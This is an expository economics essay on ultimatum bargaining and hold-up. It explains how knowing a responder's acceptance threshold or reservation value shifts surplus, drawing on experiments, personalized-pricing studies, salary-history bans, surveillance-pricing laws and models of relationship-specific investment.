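# Ultimatum Bargaining and Hold-up When One Side Knows the Other's Acceptance Threshold

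## The ultimatum game and two meanings of "the least she will accept"

In ultimatum bargaining, one party, the proposer, makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, and the other, the responder, can only accept or reject it. An employer's final wage offer and a buyer's last price are examples. If the responder accepts, the deal yields a surplus, which is what the two parties get in total from the deal minus what they would get in total without it. If she rejects the offer, there is no deal, which is called an impasse, and each side gets only its reservation value, which is what it has without the other.

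The proposer's offer depends heavily on what the proposer knows. An employer with only a rough idea of the lowest wage a candidate will accept has to leave some room for error, while an employer who can forecast the exact figure can offer just that. This can also discourage investment before the offer is made, because a worker who expects to get only the minimum has less reason to learn a skill that only this employer can use. Economists call this problem hold-up, in which one side takes the gains from the other's investment after the other has made it and cannot undo it. How much a predictable responder stands to lose depends on exactly what the proposer has forecast, because "the least she will accept" can mean two different things.

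### The rules and the standard prediction

*More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* (Güth and Kocher, 2013) sets out the rules formally. The proposer splits a pie of size *p* into *x* for himself and *y* for the responder, where neither share is negative and *x* + *y* = *p*. The responder sees the split. If she accepts it, he gets *x* and she gets *y*; if she rejects it, both get nothing. Both reservation values are therefore zero in the basic game, so the whole pie is surplus.

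Suppose the pie is 100 coins and each player cares only about his or her own coins. Game theorists solve such a game by backward induction, which means working out the last move first. The responder moves last. She accepts any offer of 1 coin or more, because she gets 0 if she rejects it. An offer of 0 leaves her indifferent. The proposer can work this out before he moves, so he keeps at least 99 coins and offers her 1, or perhaps 0 if he trusts her to accept when she has nothing to gain either way.

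This prediction is stronger than the basic solution concept of game theory supports. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, and in this game any split can result from one. Suppose the responder's rule is to accept 60 coins or more and refuse anything less. The proposer's best reply is to offer 60, since that leaves him 40 instead of nothing. When he offers 60, she loses nothing by having this rule, because she never has to refuse. The same argument works for any other number.

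Subgame-perfect equilibrium, a refinement introduced by Reinhard Selten, removes all but the most lopsided of these splits. It requires each player's plan to be the best one at every point the game could reach, including points it never does. A responder with the rule above plans to refuse 59 coins, but she would do better to take them if they were offered. Her threat is not credible, meaning the proposer has no reason to expect her to carry it out.

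Backward induction gives this result only if we assume that players want only money for themselves. In *How Werner Güth's ultimatum game shaped our understanding of social behavior*, van Damme, Binmore and colleagues (2014) stress that this is an additional assumption. The axioms of utility theory let a player care about the whole outcome, including the other person's share. A responder who refuses 59 coins may therefore be rational but care about something other than the coins.

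### How people play

Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze (1982), in *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining*, ran the first experiment, in which pairs divided 4 to 10 German marks. Proposers offered 37% on average, and one responder turned down 1.20 marks out of 4. Falk adds in the lecture slides *Experimental and behavioral economics* that 7 of the 21 proposers offered an equal split. When the subjects played again a week later, the average offer fell to 32%, closer to the theoretical prediction, and responders rejected more offers, 5 of the 21.

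Later experiments had similar results. Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2003), in *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments*, pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found an average offer of 40.4% and an average rejection rate of 16.2%. Offers varied a fair amount. For example, 21 participants in Peru offered 26% on average, and 11 in Japan offered 51%. Larger pies lower the rejection rate but hardly change the share that proposers offer. The predicted offer falls by less than six percentage points between the smallest pie in the data and the largest, which was worth about a sixth of a year's income per head. In their survey, Güth and Kocher put the usual offer at 40 to 50% and report that acceptance drops quickly toward zero for offers below 20%. They also note that proposers split the pie evenly partly because it is a windfall. When Güth and Reinhard Tietz auctioned off the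 two roles, and proposers paid about twice as much as responders for theirs, hardly anyone split equally and offers clustered around a third.

One family of explanations for why a responder refuses money is inequality aversion, meaning that she dislikes getting less than the proposer. In the best-known version, by Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, she values an offer at her own payoff minus α times the gap between the proposer's share and hers. An offer of *y* out of 100, with *y* below 50, is then worth *y* − α(100 − 2*y*) to her, and she accepts if that is at least zero. If α is one half, she refuses any offer below 25.

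A second explanation is reciprocity, in which responders react to the intention behind an offer as well as its size. Van Damme and colleagues cite evidence that people are more likely to accept a 9–1 split when chance produced it or when the rules gave the proposer no other choice. A pure dislike of inequality would not explain this difference.

A third appeals to moral rules. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025), in *Social preferences or moral concerns*, model a person who asks what would happen if everyone adopted her strategy. In their model, a responder refuses a positive offer if and only if she has some spite, so this kind of moral reasoning cannot produce a refusal by itself. Spite here means putting negative weight on the proposer's payoff when he is ahead, which in their setting is the same as disliking being behind. Where spite is low, stronger moral concern raises the threshold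 further. Their estimates also include two types of people who refuse low offers, one that gives nothing when the recipient cannot refuse and one that gives a substantial share, so a person's generosity is a poor guide to what she will turn down.

Another possibility is that responders are selfish and refuse offers by mistake. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021) tested this in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*. If refusals were mistakes, the most common minimum demand should be close to zero, and higher demands should be steadily rarer. Experimenters observe a different pattern, so the refusals do not seem to be just mistakes.

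The ordinary version of the game doesn't show those demands, because a responder answers only one offer. An experimenter who sees her accept 40 doesn't learn whether she would have accepted less. Experimenters can observe the demands with the strategy method, in which the responder commits to her answers before she learns the offer. She either responds to every possible offer or names a single cutoff, her minimum acceptable offer. All the strategy-method studies that Oosterbeek and colleagues include use the cutoff.

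The method has two drawbacks. A single cutoff cannot describe the few people who refuse offers of more than half. Asking for a cutoff also seems to change behavior somewhat, since in the pooled data responders are less willing to accept under the strategy method and proposers offer more. Still, the cutoff is the number a proposer would most like to know.

### Reservation value and acceptance threshold

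The cutoff differs from a reservation value. Suppose a seller has a machine that is worth 100 to a buyer, and a dealer has a standing offer of 60 for it. Her reservation value is 60, since selling for less would leave her worse off than selling to the dealer. If the buyer has no other use for his money, the surplus is 40. If she has decided to refuse anything under 75, then her acceptance threshold, the smallest offer she will in fact accept, is 75.

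Her reservation value depends on her alternatives, so it changes when the dealer raises his bid or goes out of business. Her threshold is a policy, which she may set at 60 or anywhere above (below 60 would be a mistake), and it can change even if nothing happens in the market for machines.

If a buyer offers the seller her reservation value of 60, she gains no surplus. She either accepts and is no better off than with the dealer, or holds to her policy and there is an impasse. If the buyer offers her threshold instead, she gets the difference between her threshold and her reservation value, here 15 of the 40. Knowing the dealer's offer therefore doesn't tell the buyer what price will close the deal, and a buyer who can predict her answer doesn't need to know about the dealer.

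In the laboratory the reservation value stays fixed at zero, so it is easy to see the acceptance threshold move on its own. People accept the 9–1 split more readily from a lottery than from a person, although refusing pays nothing either way. Competition between responders also moves the threshold. CORE Econ's *Fair farmers, self-interested students*, a textbook chapter, describes an experiment by Urs Fischbacher, Christina Fong and Ernst Fehr in which two responders face the same proposer, and one of them gets the deal if both accept. A responder who refuses still gets zero, but her refusal no longer reliably punishes the proposer, since the other responder may accept, and responders refuse less. The average accepted offer was 43% of the pie with one responder and 26% with two.

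The distinction is clearer in money than in terms of what the responder cares about. When the inequality-averse responder with a threshold of 25 is offered exactly 25, the gap between the players is 50, and her dislike of it cancels the value of the 25 coins, so she feels no better off than if she had refused. A proposer would see no difference between her and a responder who cares only about money but refuses anything under 25 as a matter of policy, yet accepting 25 makes the second responder better off by the full amount.

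### What a forecast of the threshold is worth

Ordinary proposers do not know the responder's threshold. Güth and Kocher wrote in 2013 that researchers could not predict it from a person's observable traits either. A proposer can know roughly how thresholds are spread across the population and choose the offer that does best against that spread.

Suppose there are 100 coins to divide, the responder's reservation value is zero, and thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 50. An offer of *y* up to 50 then succeeds with probability *y*/50, and the proposer expects (100 − *y*) × *y*/50. If he offers 25, he keeps 75 half the time, for an average of 37.5. Offering 40 raises the average to 48, and offering 50 raises it to 50. Offers above 50 leave him with less and are no more likely to be accepted. His best offer is therefore 50, which everyone accepts, so the two sides split the coins equally even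 though he is entirely selfish and most responders would have taken much less.

If the proposer knows each responder's threshold, he offers exactly that amount and everyone still accepts. The average offer is 25, so he keeps 75 on average. Everyone already accepted before he had this knowledge, so it adds nothing to the total and only moves an average of 25 coins per deal from responders to him. A responder with a threshold of 50 loses nothing, while one who would have accepted anything loses all 50. Each responder now earns her threshold, whereas before the forecast every threshold between 0 and 50 earned the same 50 coins. A disposition to refuse low offers can therefore earn her more once proposers can find out the least she will accept.

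Real thresholds are less evenly spread than this. CORE Econ reproduces acceptance rates from a study by Joseph Henrich and colleagues for a group of Kenyan farmers and one of American students. The table shows the share of responders who accept each offer and the percentage of the pie a proposer can expect to keep.

| Offer | Farmers accepting | Proposer expects | Students accepting | Proposer expects |
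|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 0 | 60% | 54 |
| 20% | 10% | 8 | 65% | 52 |
| 30% | 52% | 36 | 85% | 60 |
| 40% | 96% | 58 | 90% | 54 |
| 50% | 100% | 50 | 100% | 50 |

A selfish proposer should offer 40% to a farmer and 30% to a student, and those were the most common offers in the two groups. (CORE's text gives the farmers' acceptance rate for a 40% offer as 89%, which would lower the proposer's expected payoff from 58 to 53 but not change the ranking of the offers.) So a sizeable offer doesn't prove that the proposer is generous, since he may only have a decent idea of what people refuse.

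The same figures allow a rough estimate of what a proposer would gain from a perfect forecast. If each responder has a single threshold and offers move in steps of ten, a proposer who always matched the threshold would keep about 66% of the pie against the farmers, up from 58% with the best blind offer, and 80% against the students, up from 60%. Part of that gain comes from avoiding refusals, since 4% of farmers and 15% of students turn down the best blind offer. The rest comes from the responders' share, which falls on average from about 38% to 34% for the farmers and from about 26% to 20% for the students.

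This arithmetic assumes that the thresholds stay fixed, which may not hold. The farmers and students faced proposers who could not see their thresholds, so a more demanding responder ended without a deal more often and got no better offers. If the proposer can see the threshold and offers exactly that amount, a responder who demands more gets more, up to the point where the proposer would rather have no deal.

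## What the stronger side gains by knowing or estimating the reservation value

When thresholds were spread evenly from 0 to 50 coins, a perfect forecast only moved coins from responders to the proposer, because everyone already accepted the best blind offer. In many markets, some responders reject the best blind offer. A better-informed proposer can make deals that would otherwise have failed, and it matters who gets the extra surplus.

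In the usual model, the seller (the proposer) names a price and buyers (the responders) take it or leave it. A buyer who walks away keeps her money, so her reservation value, the most she can pay without ending up worse off, is what the good is worth to her. The model assumes that she has no policy of refusing poor deals and buys at any price up to that value, so her acceptance threshold equals her reservation value.

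### One price for everyone, or a price for each buyer

Suppose potential buyers' values are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the good costs nothing to supply. At a price of *p*, a share 1 − *p* of them buy, so the seller earns *p*(1 − *p*) per potential buyer. He earns the most, 1/4, at a price of 1/2.

Half the buyers buy at that price. They gain 1/4 each on average, or 1/8 per person across the whole market. The other half go without, although the good costs nothing to supply and is worth 1/4 to them on average, so surplus of 1/8 per person is lost. If everyone had bought, total surplus would have been 1/2 per person.

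Now suppose the seller knows each buyer's value and charges her exactly that, which economists call perfect or first-degree price discrimination. Everyone buys, the seller's profit doubles to 1/2, and the buyers keep no surplus. Half of the increase comes from sales he used to lose, and half from buyers who used to pay less than their value. The 1/8 that those buyers kept was an information rent, meaning they had it only because the seller couldn't tell them apart.

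Full knowledge therefore produces the largest possible surplus. An article in The Sling, a publication on competition policy, explains that the extra sales do not benefit buyers when the seller's knowledge is perfect, although defenders of personalized prices sometimes claim they do. A shopper who would pay at most $2.65 for a dozen eggs, and pays $2.65, is as well off as if she had kept the money. The new buyers could gain only if someone taxed the profits and gave them a share.

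### What partial knowledge can do

A seller with partial information about his buyers can sort them into groups and charge each group its own price. In *The Limits of Price Discrimination*, Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2015) worked out every division of the surplus that such sorting can produce.

The division of gains between the seller and the buyers has three obvious limits. Buyers can't end up with less than zero, since nobody pays more than her value. The seller can't earn less than he would by charging everyone the same price, since he could always ignore the groups and do that. And the two sides together can't get more than the total value of the good to all the buyers. Bergemann and colleagues proved that any division within these limits can result from some way of sorting the buyers into groups, with the seller charging each group a price that is best for him.

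On a graph, the possible divisions of surplus form a triangle. In the market with values from 0 to 1, the corner for full knowledge gives the seller 1/2 and the buyers nothing. At the second corner, the seller and the buyers each get 1/4, which Tekdir (2026), in *The Limits of Price Discrimination When the Market Is Unknown*, gives as the most the buyers can get from sorting in this market. At the third corner, the seller still earns 1/4 but the buyers get nothing, so half the possible surplus is lost. The buyers get 1/8 without any sorting, so partial knowledge can double what they get or reduce it to zero, in both cases without raising the seller's earnings.

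Buyers can gain when the seller learns about them, as an example from an earlier version of the paper (Bergemann, Brooks and Morris 2013) shows. Equal numbers of buyers value a good at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Say there are 225 buyers, 45 at each value. The seller's most profitable single price is 3, which 135 buyers pay, so the seller earns 405. Those buyers gain 135 in total, and the 90 who value the good at 1 or 2 don't buy it. Now someone sorts the buyers into three groups and tells the seller which group each belongs to.

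| Group | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 | Value 4 | Value 5 | Price | Seller earns | Buyers gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 81 | 90 |
| B | 0 | 36 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 2 | 216 | 144 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 3 | 108 | 36 |

In group A the seller could charge 3, but only 27 people would pay it, and he would earn 81, the same as by charging everyone 1. Group A has so many low-value buyers that the higher price would not raise his earnings, and the few high-value buyers get the low price too. Group B works the same way. Across the three groups the seller still earns 405, everyone buys, and the buyers' gain doubles to 270.

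Buyers gain only if their value is above the lowest in their group. All 45 buyers with a value of 1 now get the good, but they pay 1 for it and are no better off. *The Limits of Price Discrimination with a Bayesian Seller* (2026) gives an example in which buyers gain nothing under a single price, while sorting makes both the seller and the buyers strictly better off.

 

A seller who wants more profit has no reason to sort buyers as in the three-group example, so the example does not predict what sellers will do with data. The sorting has to put people with the same value into different groups at random, so three buyers who all value the good at 5 may pay 1, 2 and 3. Bergemann and colleagues note that an internet company selling data to sellers would want to sell as much as possible, while a company that wanted to help consumers could tell sellers only which of these groups each buyer is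 in. Even then, buyers who knew their own values would have a reason to misreport them. The seller is also indifferent between the low price and 3 in each group, although a slightly different mix of buyers would make him prefer the low price and leave buyers almost as well off.

Tekdir bounds how much buyers could keep when all that is known is that their values lie between 0 and 1. If no single price earns the seller more than π, the share of buyers with a value of at least *t* can't exceed π/*t*, because otherwise charging *t* would earn him more than π. Adding up the largest shares this allows gives a total value of π + π ln(1/π). The seller gets at least π of it, which leaves the buyers at most π ln(1/π). This limit is about 0.35 when π is 1/4, and it never exceeds 1/e, or about 0.37. It can be reached without sorting buyers, in a market with just enough high-value buyers that the seller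 earns the same at every price from π upward and so has no reason to prefer a high one.

### Estimates with errors

A party that predicts other people's thresholds usually has a slightly inaccurate estimate for each person. In the earlier pie-division example, now with a pie of size 1, the proposer estimates the threshold as *s*, and the true threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from *s* − *e* to *s* + *e*.

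An offer of *y* in that range succeeds with probability (*y* − *s* + *e*)/2*e*, and the proposer then keeps 1 − *y*. If he raises the offer a little, he closes a few more deals, each worth 1 − *y* to him, but pays slightly more in every deal he would have closed anyway. He gains from the increase as long as 1 − *y* is larger than *y* − *s* + *e*, that is, when *y* is below (1 + *s* − *e*)/2.

If 1 − *s* is at least 3*e*, that point lies at or beyond the top of the range. The proposer then offers *s* + *e*, which the responder always accepts, and she gets on average *e* more than her threshold. With *s* = 0.2 and *e* = 0.1, he offers 0.3 and keeps 0.7. With perfect knowledge he would have kept 0.8 on average, so his error transfers an average of 0.1 from him to her.

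When the error is larger, guaranteeing acceptance would require too high an offer, so the proposer offers (1 + *s* − *e*)/2 and some responders refuse. With *s* = 0.4 and *e* = 0.4, thresholds run from 0 to 0.8, he offers 0.5, and 62.5% of responders accept. He expects 0.3125, compared with 0.6 if he knew each threshold exactly. Responders get about 0.156 above their thresholds on average, counting those who refuse as zero.

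Better estimates don't always hurt responders as a group. Suppose the proposer learns only which half of the range each responder's threshold is in for this last group. He offers 0.4 to the lower half, and everyone accepts. He offers 0.7 to the upper half, and three quarters accept. Responders in the lower half lose 0.1 each compared with the old offer of 0.5. Those in the upper half gain 0.1 on average, because some get a better offer and others get a deal for the first time. These changes cancel, so the responders' total surplus stays the same and the proposer gets all of the new surplus.

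If he keeps halving the ranges, the results for the same people are as follows.

| Error *e* | Responders who accept | Proposer expects | Responders get above threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 62.5% | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| 0.2 | 87.5% | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 100% | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.05 | 100% | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 100% | 0.60 | 0 |

Once every responder accepts, no deals are being lost, so anything the proposer gains from a better estimate comes from the responders' share.

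CCIA, a trade association for computer and communications companies, argues that many stores are uncertain what a customer would pay and price below their best guess, which leaves the customer some surplus. That is consistent with the case of small errors, but the surplus in that case equals the error, so the argument gives little reason to expect that customers will still have a surplus when stores' data improve.

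### An experiment with personalized prices

Dubé and Misra tested this with ZipRecruiter, an online recruiting service, in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2022). The customers were small employers, most with fewer than 50 staff, who wanted to fill one to three jobs. ZipRecruiter charged them $99 a month, and serving an extra customer cost it almost nothing.

In the first experiment, in August and September 2015, ZipRecruiter quoted 7,867 prospective customers one of ten prices at random, from $19 to $399. Dubé and Misra used the results to estimate how customers' responses to price depended on what they had entered in the registration form, such as their state, the type of job and the benefits on offer. They then calculated the most profitable single price and the most profitable price for each customer. They also calculated a version capped at $499, because ZipRecruiter's managers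 thought higher prices might create ill will.

| Pricing | Monthly price | Revenue per prospective customer | Average customer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single price | $327 | $39.01 | $95.22 |
| Personalized | $126 to $6,292 | $46.57 | $71.41 |
| Personalized with cap | $126 to $499 | $42.21 | $93.28 |

Personalized prices without a cap raise revenue by 19% and lower customers' total surplus by 25%. Even so, 63% of customers get a price below $327. The customers who lose are a minority with high willingness to pay, and they tend to be larger firms. With the cap, revenue rises by 8% and customers' surplus falls by only 2%.

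Without the cap, customers lose about $24 each and ZipRecruiter gains less than $8, so total surplus falls. This can happen because ZipRecruiter only estimates what each customer will pay, and some customers who get a very high price will turn it down. A seller who knew every buyer's value would never lose a sale, so total surplus would not fall. The size of the loss is uncertain because about a quarter of the uncapped prices were above $399, the highest price in the experiment, so the estimates at those prices are extrapolations. The surplus figures also come from the model, since nobody observed what customers would have been willing to pay.

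The revenue figures have better support, because Dubé and Misra ran a second experiment in October and November 2015 with 5,315 new small employers. ZipRecruiter charged some $99, some $249, and the rest a personalized price of up to $499. Revenue per prospective customer was $22.57 at $99, $37.79 at $249, and $41.59 with personalized prices, close to what the model had predicted. The difference between the last two is suggestive but not conclusive (p = 0.069).

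Whether customers gained also depends on the comparison. Every personalized price in the first calculation was above the $99 they had been paying. Soon after the first experiment, ZipRecruiter raised its standard price to $249. Compared with that price, the capped personalized prices lower customers' surplus by 11%. Most of the possible increase in revenue came from learning about overall demand. Moving from $99 to the best single price added about $14 per prospective customer, and personalizing without a cap added less than $8 more.

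Dubé and Misra also recalculated the prices using only some types of customer information. Every version left customers worse off in total than the best single price did. But some versions with less information were worse for customers than the version with all of it, so a rule that bans sellers from using only some types of information can hurt customers.

### Laws against asking about past pay

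In hiring, the employer makes the offer and can use an applicant's past pay to estimate the lowest wage she will accept. By May 2025, 22 US states and 24 local jurisdictions had passed salary-history bans, which bar employers from asking applicants about their current or past pay (Tunc, 2025).

Past pay is also a clue to how productive an applicant is, so the effect of a ban is hard to predict. An employer who can't see past pay may offer more to an applicant who was underpaid, but may doubt the ability of one who was well paid and offer her less.

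Bessen, Denk and Meng (2021), in *Perpetuating Wage Inequality*, compared pay changes in places that adopted salary history bans with those elsewhere over the same period. After the bans, employers posted wages in job advertisements more often, and people who changed jobs earned more, with increases of 6.4% for women and 7.6% for non-white workers. HR Dive, a trade publication, reports later Boston University research in which new hires got an average raise of 7.9% in places with a ban and 3.9% in places without one.

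In another study that HR Dive also covered, the average earnings of new hires fell after the bans, though slightly less for women. The explanation was that employers with less information assumed applicants were worse and offered them less. The two sets of results conflict on whether new hires gained on average, but in both, women did somewhat better relative to men.

Employers may also lose from the bans. *Silencing Salary Talk* (Serfling and Sun, 2026) finds that bans make hiring more uncertain and raise its expected cost, and that firms make fewer long-term investments as a result.

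The bans also don't stop applicants from volunteering their past pay. According to IZA's *Do salary history bans really help level the playing field*, a research summary from a labor economics institute, 28% of workers disclose it without being asked, and another 47% would if they believed other candidates were doing so. Well-paid applicants have the most to gain from disclosing. Once many of them do, an employer can take silence as a sign of low pay, and the people the law was meant to protect lose some of its benefit.

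### Prices based on shoppers' data

Critics call it surveillance pricing when a seller uses data about a person, such as her location or browsing history, to set the price she is offered. The best-known recent evidence comes from groceries. IBTimes UK's *New York Just Banned Shops From Charging You More* (2026) describes an investigation that Consumer Reports and two other groups published in December 2025. Nearly 400 volunteers in four cities used the delivery service Instacart to buy identical baskets from the same stores at the same time. They saw at least two prices for 74% of the items, and the gap between the highest and lowest price reached 23%.

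This shows that shoppers paid different prices, but not that the prices depended on who they were. Instacart said it had varied them at random as a test, and it ended the program that month. Random prices don't single out people who would pay more, but a test like this can be a first step toward personalized prices. ZipRecruiter collected the data for its personalized prices by charging random ones.

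Some states have restricted surveillance pricing without waiting for better evidence. Maryland's law took effect on October 1, 2026. According to National Law Review's *Maryland Enacts First-of-its-Kind Ban on Surveillance Pricing for Grocery Sales* (2026), it bars large grocery stores and food delivery services from using a shopper's personal data to set her price, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation and $25,000 for repeat offenses. Connecticut passed a similar law the same year. New Jersey followed in July with a law on groceries and household goods that takes effect in August 2027. It is the first to let shoppers sue, according to Mondaq's *New Jersey Enacts First-In-The-Nation Private Right Of Action For Surveillance Pricing*.

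In June 2026, New York's legislature passed a broader bill, the One Fair Price Act, which would be the first ban to cover the whole economy (Kallen, Auty and Sebastian, 2026, *How State Actions Are Reshaping Surveillance Pricing Risk*). It needs Governor Kathy Hochul's signature, and she has until the end of 2026 to act. New York City's council passed its own ban on November 12 (Berg, 2026, *NYC Becomes 2nd City To Ban Data-Driven Pricing*). The vote was 44 to 5 (Common Dreams, *New York City Fights 'Predatory Corporate Tactics' With Ban on Surveillance Pricing*), and the bill becomes law after 30 days unless the mayor, who supports it, vetoes it. The New York measures and the Maryland and New Jersey laws all concern what consumers pay, so they don't cover wage offers.

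A ban of this kind pushes a seller back toward one price for everyone. If other customers resemble ZipRecruiter's, that helps the people who would have paid the most and raises the price for many others. The laws' exceptions reduce this effect but also weaken the protection. Maryland still allows promotions and loyalty discounts, so a store that wants to charge one shopper $3 and another $5 could list the item at $5 and give the first shopper $2 off.

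Maryland also lets a store offer a special price to shoppers who agree to share their data. Shoppers who expect a lower price are the most likely to agree. The store can then guess that those who decline would pay more, much as an employer can draw conclusions about an applicant who does not disclose her past pay.

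## Hold-up: why expected extraction deters investment

In the cases so far, the surplus existed before the two sides met, and better information changed only how much of it they realized and who got it. But often one side must first create the surplus by investing money or effort, as when a supplier builds a plant next to its only customer. How much it invests depends on how much of the return it expects to keep.

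Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, use a printing press to illustrate the problem. The owner installs it for a publisher who has agreed to pay $5,500 a day. The press costs her $1,500 a day to run and $4,000 a day to pay for, so she just breaks even. Once it is installed, she can recover only $1,000 of the $4,000 by moving it elsewhere. The lowest rent worth accepting therefore falls from $5,500 before she invests to $2,500 afterwards. If the publisher then refuses to pay more than $2,600, she does better to accept than to remove the press.

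If a second publisher nearby would pay $3,500 a day, the first can take at most $2,000 a day from the press owner instead of $3,000. The better he knows his rival's bid, the closer he can cut his own payment to it without losing the press.

The owner can also hold up the publisher. A newspaper can't wait for another press, so she could claim that her press has broken down and ask for more money. Klein and colleagues point out that newspaper publishers generally own their presses, while book publishers, who are in less of a hurry and can use a press anywhere in the country, generally don't.

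Oliver Williamson had described a similar danger in 1975 that arises when a buyer has many possible suppliers before an investment and very few afterwards. Paul Grout formalized the problem in 1984 with a model in which a firm and a union cannot sign a binding wage contract. The firm invests less because it expects the union to bargain later for part of the return. Oliver Hart and John Moore showed in 1988 that even parties with a contract may invest too little if they can always renegotiate it.

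Hold-up can occur only when an investment is worth more inside the relationship than outside it, no enforceable contract covers the returns, and the parties bargain after the investor has paid. If the owner could move her press to another publisher at no loss, or if a court would reliably make the first publisher pay $5,500, he could not push the rent down.

### What full extraction costs the stronger side

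Suppose the responder can spend *i* on an investment before the proposer makes his offer. The investment creates a value of 2√*i* if they make a deal and nothing if they don't. The best investment for them jointly is 1, which creates a value of 2 and a net gain of 1.

If she expects a share *s* of the value, she chooses *i* to maximize 2*s*√*i* − *i*. One more unit of investment brings her *s*/√*i* and costs her 1, so she stops when √*i* = *s*. She therefore invests *s*², which creates a value of 2*s*. She nets 2*s*² − *s*² = *s*², and the proposer gets 2*s*(1 − *s*).

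| Investor's share | She invests | Value created | She nets | Proposer gets | Total net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/4 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| 1/2 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 3/4 | 0.56 | 1.50 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

Hold-up is most severe when the proposer knows the responder's reservation value. The responder's investment is worth nothing without him, so her reservation value is zero however much she has spent. If she has no policy of refusing low offers, he offers her nothing or next to nothing. She foresees this and doesn't invest, which leaves no surplus for him to take. Perfect knowledge doubled the seller's profit in the earlier case because buyers' values were fixed.

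An investment that is partly useful elsewhere gives her some protection. If she could get a fraction *k* of the value from someone else, the proposer has to offer her at least that much, and she invests *k*². She therefore has a reason to prefer general skills to skills that only he can use, even when the latter would create more value.

The proposer's own payoff is highest, at 1/2, when he leaves the responder half the value. This gives him a selfish reason to limit extraction, but he has to commit to the limit before she invests. Once she has spent 0.25 and created a value of 1, he would rather keep all of it than give her the half he promised. If she expects him to keep it all, she won't invest, so he gains from binding himself in advance.

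His interest in restraint doesn't guarantee her a good deal. If he can observe her investment and commit to a payment that depends on it, he can promise her slightly more than 1 for investing 1. That covers her costs, so she invests efficiently, and he keeps nearly the whole net gain.

### Contracts, ownership and repeated dealing

The most direct way to bind the proposer is a contract. Klein and colleagues explain that this is often expensive because the parties have to foresee what might happen, write it down, and later prove a violation in court. Even a clear contract can leave room for hold-up, since the threat of delay during a lawsuit may be enough to win better terms. Their example of high enforcement costs is Westinghouse, which cancelled its uranium supply contracts, claiming they were commercially impossible to fulfill.

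Renegotiation can also weaken a contract, because two parties who both prefer new terms can always replace the old ones. This matters most when an investment directly benefits the other side, as when a supplier improves a part that the buyer will use. In the standard theory, a contract is then useless if the parties can renegotiate. Hoppe and Schmitz tested this with 490 participants in *Can Contracts Solve the Holdup Problem?* and found that option contracts, which give one side the right but not the obligation to trade on set terms, significantly increased investment even when renegotiation was possible. One explanation, from Hart and Moore, is that people treat the contract as a reference point for what they are entitled to.

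Ownership can replace a contract as protection against hold-up. If the publisher buys the press, there is no outside owner from whom he can extract better terms. But one firm then has to manage more activities, and whoever gives up control of an asset has less reason to invest in its use. This solution is also unavailable for a worker's skills, which she cannot sell outright.

Sonnemans, Oosterbeek and Sloof (2001), in *On the relation between asset ownership and specific investments*, tested a simplified version of Hart's theory of ownership. Investment responded to the bargaining conditions in the predicted direction but was higher on average than predicted. Partners treated a large investment as fair behavior that deserved a reward, and investors anticipated this.

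Repeated dealing can protect investment without a court or a change of owner. In the model above, suppose the two sides meet every year, and the responder stops investing permanently if the proposer breaks his promise to leave her the share *s*. If he keeps his promise, he gets 2*s*(1 − *s*) each year. If he takes everything, he gets 2*s* once and nothing afterwards. If a coin next year is worth δ coins to him now, keeping his promise is worth 2*s*(1 − *s*)/(1 − δ), which is at least the 2*s* he would get by taking everything whenever *s* is no larger than δ.

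So if he values next year's payoff at least half as much as this year's, his promise of half is credible. A less patient proposer can credibly promise only a smaller share, which reduces investment and his own payoff. If both sides know which year is the last, she has no reason to invest in that year, so he loses nothing by taking everything the year before. The same reasoning applies to each earlier year, so she never invests. Foreign investors in unstable countries face a similar problem when the government may not expect to be in power for the next investment.

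*Investing in a Relationship* analyzes a case in which an investor deals repeatedly with a party who might take her returns. If both can see the returns, informal agreements can lead to more investment than formal ones, because a more valuable relationship gives each side more to lose. If only the investor can see the returns, she can keep more of them but is less able to improve incentives this way.

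An investor can create some of the same discipline within a single project. Pitchford and Snyder (2004), in *A solution to the hold-up problem involving gradual investment*, study a seller who would invest nothing if she had to spend the whole amount at once. If she invests in small steps, the buyer has a reason to pay for each step, since otherwise he loses the next one. Che and Sákovics (2004), in *A Dynamic Theory of Holdup*, let the parties keep investing until they agree on terms, and find that hold-up need not reduce investment at all if both are patient enough. These solutions depend on being able to divide the project, so they don't help a supplier whose plant is useless until it is finished.

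### Investment the other side cannot see

A proposer can take the whole return only if he knows how much the investment has changed the responder's value. Whether hiding the investment solves the hold-up problem depends on how the two sides bargain.

*The hold-up problem with flexible unobservable investments* (Krähmer, 2024) gives an example in which a seller makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer to a buyer. The good is worth 1 to her if she doesn't invest and 2 if she does, and investing costs her 0.5. If the seller can see her value, he charges a price equal to it. She would lose 0.5 by investing, so she doesn't invest. The seller earns 1, although investment would have raised the total surplus, net of its cost, to 1.5.

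Now suppose he can't see whether she invested. If she were sure that he would charge 1, she would invest, but then he would do better to charge 2. If she were sure that he would charge 2, she wouldn't invest, and he would have to charge 1 to make a sale. In the only equilibrium, both choose at random with even odds. If she invests, she gains 1 when he charges 1, which happens half the time, so on average she just covers her cost. He earns 1 on average whichever price he charges.

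There is now some investment, but neither side is better off. The investment raises the good's average value by 1/2. Half of that increase is spent on investment costs, and the other half is lost when the seller charges 2 to a buyer who hasn't invested and won't pay.

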